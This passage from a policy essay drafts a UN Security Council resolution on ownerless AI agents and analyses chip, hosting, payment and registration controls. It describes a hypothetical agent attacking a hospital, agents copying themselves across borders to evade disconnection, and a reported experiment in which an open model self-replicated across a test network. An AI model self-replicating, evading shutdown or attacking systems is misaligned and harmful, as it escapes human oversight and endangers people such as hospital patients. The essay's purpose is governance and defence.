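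States that stayed out would find it hard to buy AI chips, because Article VI requires parties to refuse such sales by default. Under Article XII, if there is credible evidence that a "State or other actor" is trying to build superintelligence, a party may sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, use military force. The other parties promise not to retaliate. A state that leaves the treaty must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains subject to the same measures.

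Even this treaty would probably not cover the agent that attacked the hospital. It regulates the training of new models much more than the running of existing ones, and an agent built from published weights may never train anything. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling how people run models would require more invasive measures.

### A draft in seven paragraphs

A new resolution could borrow its structure from Resolution 1540 and fill some of that text's gaps. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council could adopt something along these lines:

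1. For the purpose of this resolution only, an ownerless AI agent is an AI system that takes actions without a human approving each one, and for which reasonable inquiry has identified no principal.
2. States shall not release such agents, and shall not support anyone who does.
3. States shall make it a crime to release an AI agent knowing that no principal will answer for it, and to knowingly host, pay or assist an ownerless agent that is causing serious harm. A state that finds a suspect shall extradite the suspect or submit the case to its prosecutors.
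4. States shall require large data centres, hosting companies and payment firms to identify their customers and keep records.
5. States shall ensure that AI agents which buy, sell or make contracts have a registered principal, and that the businesses in paragraph 4 refuse any agent without one.
6. A state that receives credible evidence of an ownerless agent causing serious harm from its territory shall acknowledge it within six hours. It shall have the agent disconnected within twenty-four hours, and shall preserve a copy.
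7. States shall report on their laws and on every notice they receive. States able to help others shall do so. Paragraphs 4 and 5 lapse after five years unless the Council renews them.

The definition depends on what investigators have found, because nobody can prove that an agent has no owner anywhere. According to Blycha and colleagues, an agent can become an orphan because its deployer may have died, dissolved as a company, hidden its identity, or never existed as a legal person. Police who find such an agent will seldom know which of these happened, and under this wording they need not find out first. A hidden owner can end the agent's ownerless status by coming forward, but must then answer for what the agent did. The US Supreme Court put the burden of proof on pirates in 1820 for a similar reason.

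The second paragraph covers a state's own releases as well as its support for others, whereas Resolution 1540 bars only support. Without the addition, an intelligence service could launch an agent, cut every link to it and then describe it as ownerless. It would still be hard to prove that a state had done this, but a government caught doing it could not claim that its conduct fell outside the text.

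Under the criminal ban, prosecutors would have to prove knowledge. A developer who publishes model weights would not commit the crime merely because someone else later builds an agent from them. Neither would a person who dies while their agent is running. States would need a civil rule for agents whose owners die, for example that the hosting company suspends the agent until an heir takes responsibility for it. The draft uses the word "crime" because it is unclear whether Resolution 1540 requires criminal penalties. It also adds a duty to extradite or prosecute, which Resolution 1540 lacks.

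The fourth paragraph corresponds to the controls on materials, the most expensive part of the weapons resolution. Counting chips would not be enough, because the sixteen-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose suits large training runs, and a single agent may need far fewer. Hosting companies would catch more agents by checking their customers, similar to the checks Hendrycks and colleagues want for people who use sensitive AI abilities.

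Blycha and colleagues compare registration with existing rules for companies, vehicles and ships. A number plate helps a crash victim find someone to sue, even though it does not prevent the crash. They also describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration, the highest of which requires a surety bond. The bond is a guarantee posted in advance, from which a victim might collect something even if the principal had vanished. The Council would have to set a minimum standard for registers. Otherwise some governments would sell registrations without asking questions, much as flag-of-convenience states do for ships.

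The main novelty in the sixth paragraph is its deadlines. The closest model is the dispute procedure that Scher and colleagues drafted, under which a state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The chemical weapons treaty allows ten days for an explanation. They halved this because digital events move quickly, and they suspect that even five days may be too long, as it certainly would be for a hospital without patient records. The sixth paragraph's limits of six and twenty-four hours are also guesses, and negotiators might prefer a longer limit for attacks that endanger nobody. Disconnection is reversible, so the host state could act before the owner has had a hearing. If the notice proved wrong, the state that sent it should compensate the customers who lost service.

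States would have to report, whereas Resolution 1540 only "calls upon" them to do so. The reports would also provide better evidence than the 1540 matrices, which record whether a law exists, because a log of notices would show how many hours each government took to answer and whether the agent stopped.

### The hospital case under both rules

The agent that attacked the hospital in state C was running on rented servers in state A, and its model came from state B. The table compares what states would have to do under the existing duty of due diligence and under the draft.

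| Stage | Due diligence | The draft resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | A need not monitor its networks | A must already make hosting companies check who answers for an agent |
| C sends A the server's address | A must take reasonable steps, with no fixed deadline | A must reply within six hours and disconnect the agent within twenty-four |
| The agent starts a copy in state D | D must act once it knows or ought to know | D must meet the same deadlines once C notifies it |
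| Police find the person who released it in state E | E has no duty to prosecute | E must extradite the suspect or submit the case to its prosecutors |
| Investigators trace the model to B | B probably owes nothing, unless it knew of a serious risk | B owes nothing for the publication itself |

The draft would help C most if A did nothing. Under due diligence, C has to prove that A failed to act reasonably, and several governments doubt that the duty binds them in cyberspace. Under a Chapter VII resolution, C would only have to prove that it sent good evidence and that the deadline passed. C could also argue that A was to blame for any harm after the 24-hour deadline, which would ease the problem of proving causation that left Bosnia without compensation for Srebrenica.

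A would have to succeed in disconnecting a known machine on its own territory, because this is normally within a government's power. It would not have to guarantee that the attack stopped everywhere, so it would have complied even if the agent had already moved to D.

The draft's earlier safeguards could easily fail, because the agent might have rented its servers with a stolen credential, or its releaser might have registered it under a false name. If it ran on thousands of hijacked home computers, there would be no hosting company to call, and A's officials could not visit every house in a day. The text would need an exception for that case, or governments would learn to treat the deadline as a formality. The exception would still require A to warn the owners and publish a way to remove the program.

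### Why model weights are harder to control than uranium

Resolution 1540 relies heavily on the fact that weapons materials are physical. Enriching uranium takes a large plant, inspectors can weigh the product, and officials can measure a shipment before and after transport. Stolen uranium is missing from the owner's stock, but someone who steals model weights can leave the original in place and send the copy across any border without passing through customs. Many capable models are also free to download. Hendrycks and colleagues call published weights "irreversibly proliferated", and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models already released.

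The comparison works better for chips, where both proposals mainly use it, because the chip industry has unusually few places to inspect. Nvidia designs most AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print them.

But chips are harder to control than uranium, for two reasons. A customer can rent them over the internet, so a person in a country without any can still use them. And the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, whereas physics more or less fixes how much uranium a bomb needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed drops to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100 chips need about two years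 to do 10²⁴ calculations and about a week to do 10²². A model that the treaty's limits put out of reach today could then be trained without any monitoring. This is why the treaty also restricts research into better methods and lets officials lower the limits.

| Control point | Why it can work | What weakens it | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Very few companies can make advanced chips | China's growing industry; chips already sold | Probably the longest, but it does little about existing chips |
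| Large data centres | Sites with 10,000 chips or more are hard to hide | Falling computing needs | About four years at the limits above, if the trend continues |
| Unpublished weights | A few companies hold them | One theft or release | For each model, until the first leak |
| Hosting companies | An agent has to run on someone's machine | Models small enough for household devices | Already weakening for small models, longer for large ones |
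| Payments and registration | Most agents have to buy what they need | Theft and unregulated payments | As long as buying is easier than stealing |

The estimate for hosting companies depends on how well agents can survive outside data centres. Blycha and colleagues describe an experiment that Anthropic reported in October 2026. The researchers made breaking in trivial and started an openly available model on a network of eight machines. It spread to all eight in four of five trials. Each generation left notes for the next, and the rate at which later generations set themselves up on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. The researchers expected models small enough for commercial internet-connected devices to be able to do this by the end of 2026.

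A rule for hosting companies would not cover a hijacked security camera. But the experiment left out the hard part of breaking in, and a model that fits on a camera is much weaker than one that needs a data centre. For the next few years, the most dangerous agents will probably still need rented or stolen servers, whose owners a government can contact. Blycha and colleagues propose chips that would let an authority remotely stop a registered vehicle or robot, but this would not protect devices without them.

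Payments will probably remain a control point for longer, at least against agents that have to buy what they use. Blycha and colleagues expect a self-copying agent's resources to shrink as more businesses refuse unregistered agents. Those resources can also grow, since every agent that people deploy without registration adds to the population outside the system.

A resolution should therefore concentrate on the running agent, its host and its money, and not try to control old weights. The draft limits its fourth and fifth paragraphs to five years for the same reason. By then some of the controls may be useless, and governments should have to show that the rest are worth the burden they impose.

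### Surveillance, poor states, open models and safe havens

A register of agents is also a list of the people who run them. A government could use it to find a dissident whose agent translates and publishes banned news. It could also send a notice describing that agent as a dangerous attacker with no owner. China's broad definition of harmful online activity makes these abuses a realistic worry.

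Scher and colleagues face the same criticism of their treaty and concede that central monitoring creates openings for authoritarian abuse. They reply that an unregulated race to superintelligence would be worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That reply does little to justify a resolution on ownerless agents, because without one there would be more unsolved cyberattacks, but they would not give anyone supreme power.

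The resolution's text would have to provide better protection. It could limit "serious harm" to physical danger, damage to computer systems and theft, which would exclude anything an agent publishes. Registers could keep a principal's name sealed until a judge ordered its release. The text could restrict monitoring to commercial providers, since even Scher and colleagues consider it "not morally desirable" to monitor consumer computers. None of this would help people in a country whose judges do what the government tells them. The proposal would also give a state that already watches its citizens a respectable reason for doing so.

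Poorer governments would probably pass the criminal ban and struggle with the rest, as they have with Resolution 1540. But a country with few data centres also has few hosting companies to supervise, and it could share a register with its neighbours. To answer notices, it would need a statute, an official on call at all hours and a list of phone numbers. Controls on chip exports would cause more resentment. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that at the Council's debate in September 2025, developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind. Scher and colleagues regard access to chips as an incentive to join their treaty, but a government that could not afford the inspections might see it as a threat. The draft therefore leaves out chip exports.

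It also leaves the publication of models legal, which people who blame the company in B may oppose. Researchers and small firms depend on open models, and most people who download them do no harm. A narrow limit would be easier to defend. States could forbid the publication of models that tests show can survive and copy themselves without help, much as Hendrycks and colleagues would forbid the release of a model with an expert virologist's skills. But the model that spread through Anthropic's test network was already public, so such a limit would come too late for some models and could work only for stronger ones.

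Safe havens are the hardest problem, because an agent that can copy itself can keep operating if even one state ignores the rules. But the agent still has to reach its victims and spend its money, often in countries that apply the resolution. Those countries can order their internet companies to block the machines named in a notice, and their payment firms can freeze the ransom. These measures would hinder an extortion agent more than one that only destroys data.

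Scher and colleagues would allow force against a haven as a last resort, on grounds of self-defence. The parties to a treaty can agree not to retaliate against one another, but they cannot waive the rights of a state that never joined. Bombing a data centre because of one locked hospital would also be grossly disproportionate. A resolution on ownerless agents should follow the assurances that Resolution 1540's sponsors gave in 2004 and leave any enforcement to a separate Security Council decision.

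### Would the Council adopt it?

The Council's record on AI is not encouraging. South Korea convened a high-level debate on 24 September 2025, at which Secretary-General António Guterres called for international rules. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reports that he warned against letting "killer robots" seize control of warfare, but he was talking mainly about weapons that armies use. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) had already found that members held "diverging views" on whether the Council should deal with threats from AI.

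On 31 December 2025, as its term on the Security Council ended, Slovenia issued a joint statement with Denmark, Greece and France, the only permanent member to join. The four promised to keep following what AI means for the Council's work, but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center attributes the careful wording to disagreement among UN members about whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

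On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. A week later, *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, identified five gaps in the Council's handling of AI. Two bear directly on a resolution about ownerless agents. The Council has trouble attributing responsibility for what AI does, and it has barely worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39, the finding it must make before using Chapter VII. The Center also found that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new committee on AI, and it recommends regular briefings and better use of existing bodies instead.

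Three permanent members could each find a reason to veto such a resolution. Russia opposes giving the 1540 Committee oversight powers, and might object to a new committee that logs how fast governments respond. China dislikes export controls that could hold back developing countries. The United States has avoided compulsory approval of AI models. Blycha and colleagues note that the part of Executive Order 14409 on advanced models does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or publishing them.

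A short resolution could avoid all three objections by containing only the definition, the ban on state releases, the criminal ban and the duty to answer notices. It would have no committee, chip controls or limits on publishing models. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on dangerous weapons out of self-preservation, and no state can count an agent that nobody controls as an ally. But a shared interest alone was not enough in 2003 either. Resolution 1540 followed the attacks of September 2001 and the exposure of a nuclear smuggling network. The AI incidents of 2026 did not put the same pressure on the Council because all the agents involved had owners whom national courts could pursue.

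It might be easier to start with a voluntary agreement in a smaller forum. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and could then propose principles on human oversight of AI, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

All five permanent members of the Council belong to the G20, which has no formal veto but depends on consensus and cannot make binding law. The duty to answer notices would suit a voluntary G20 agreement. Each member could name a contact and publish how often it met an agreed response time. This would test the deadlines before they became compulsory, in countries that probably have most of the world's data centres. However, a state outside the group would have no duties under the agreement, and an agent could move there.
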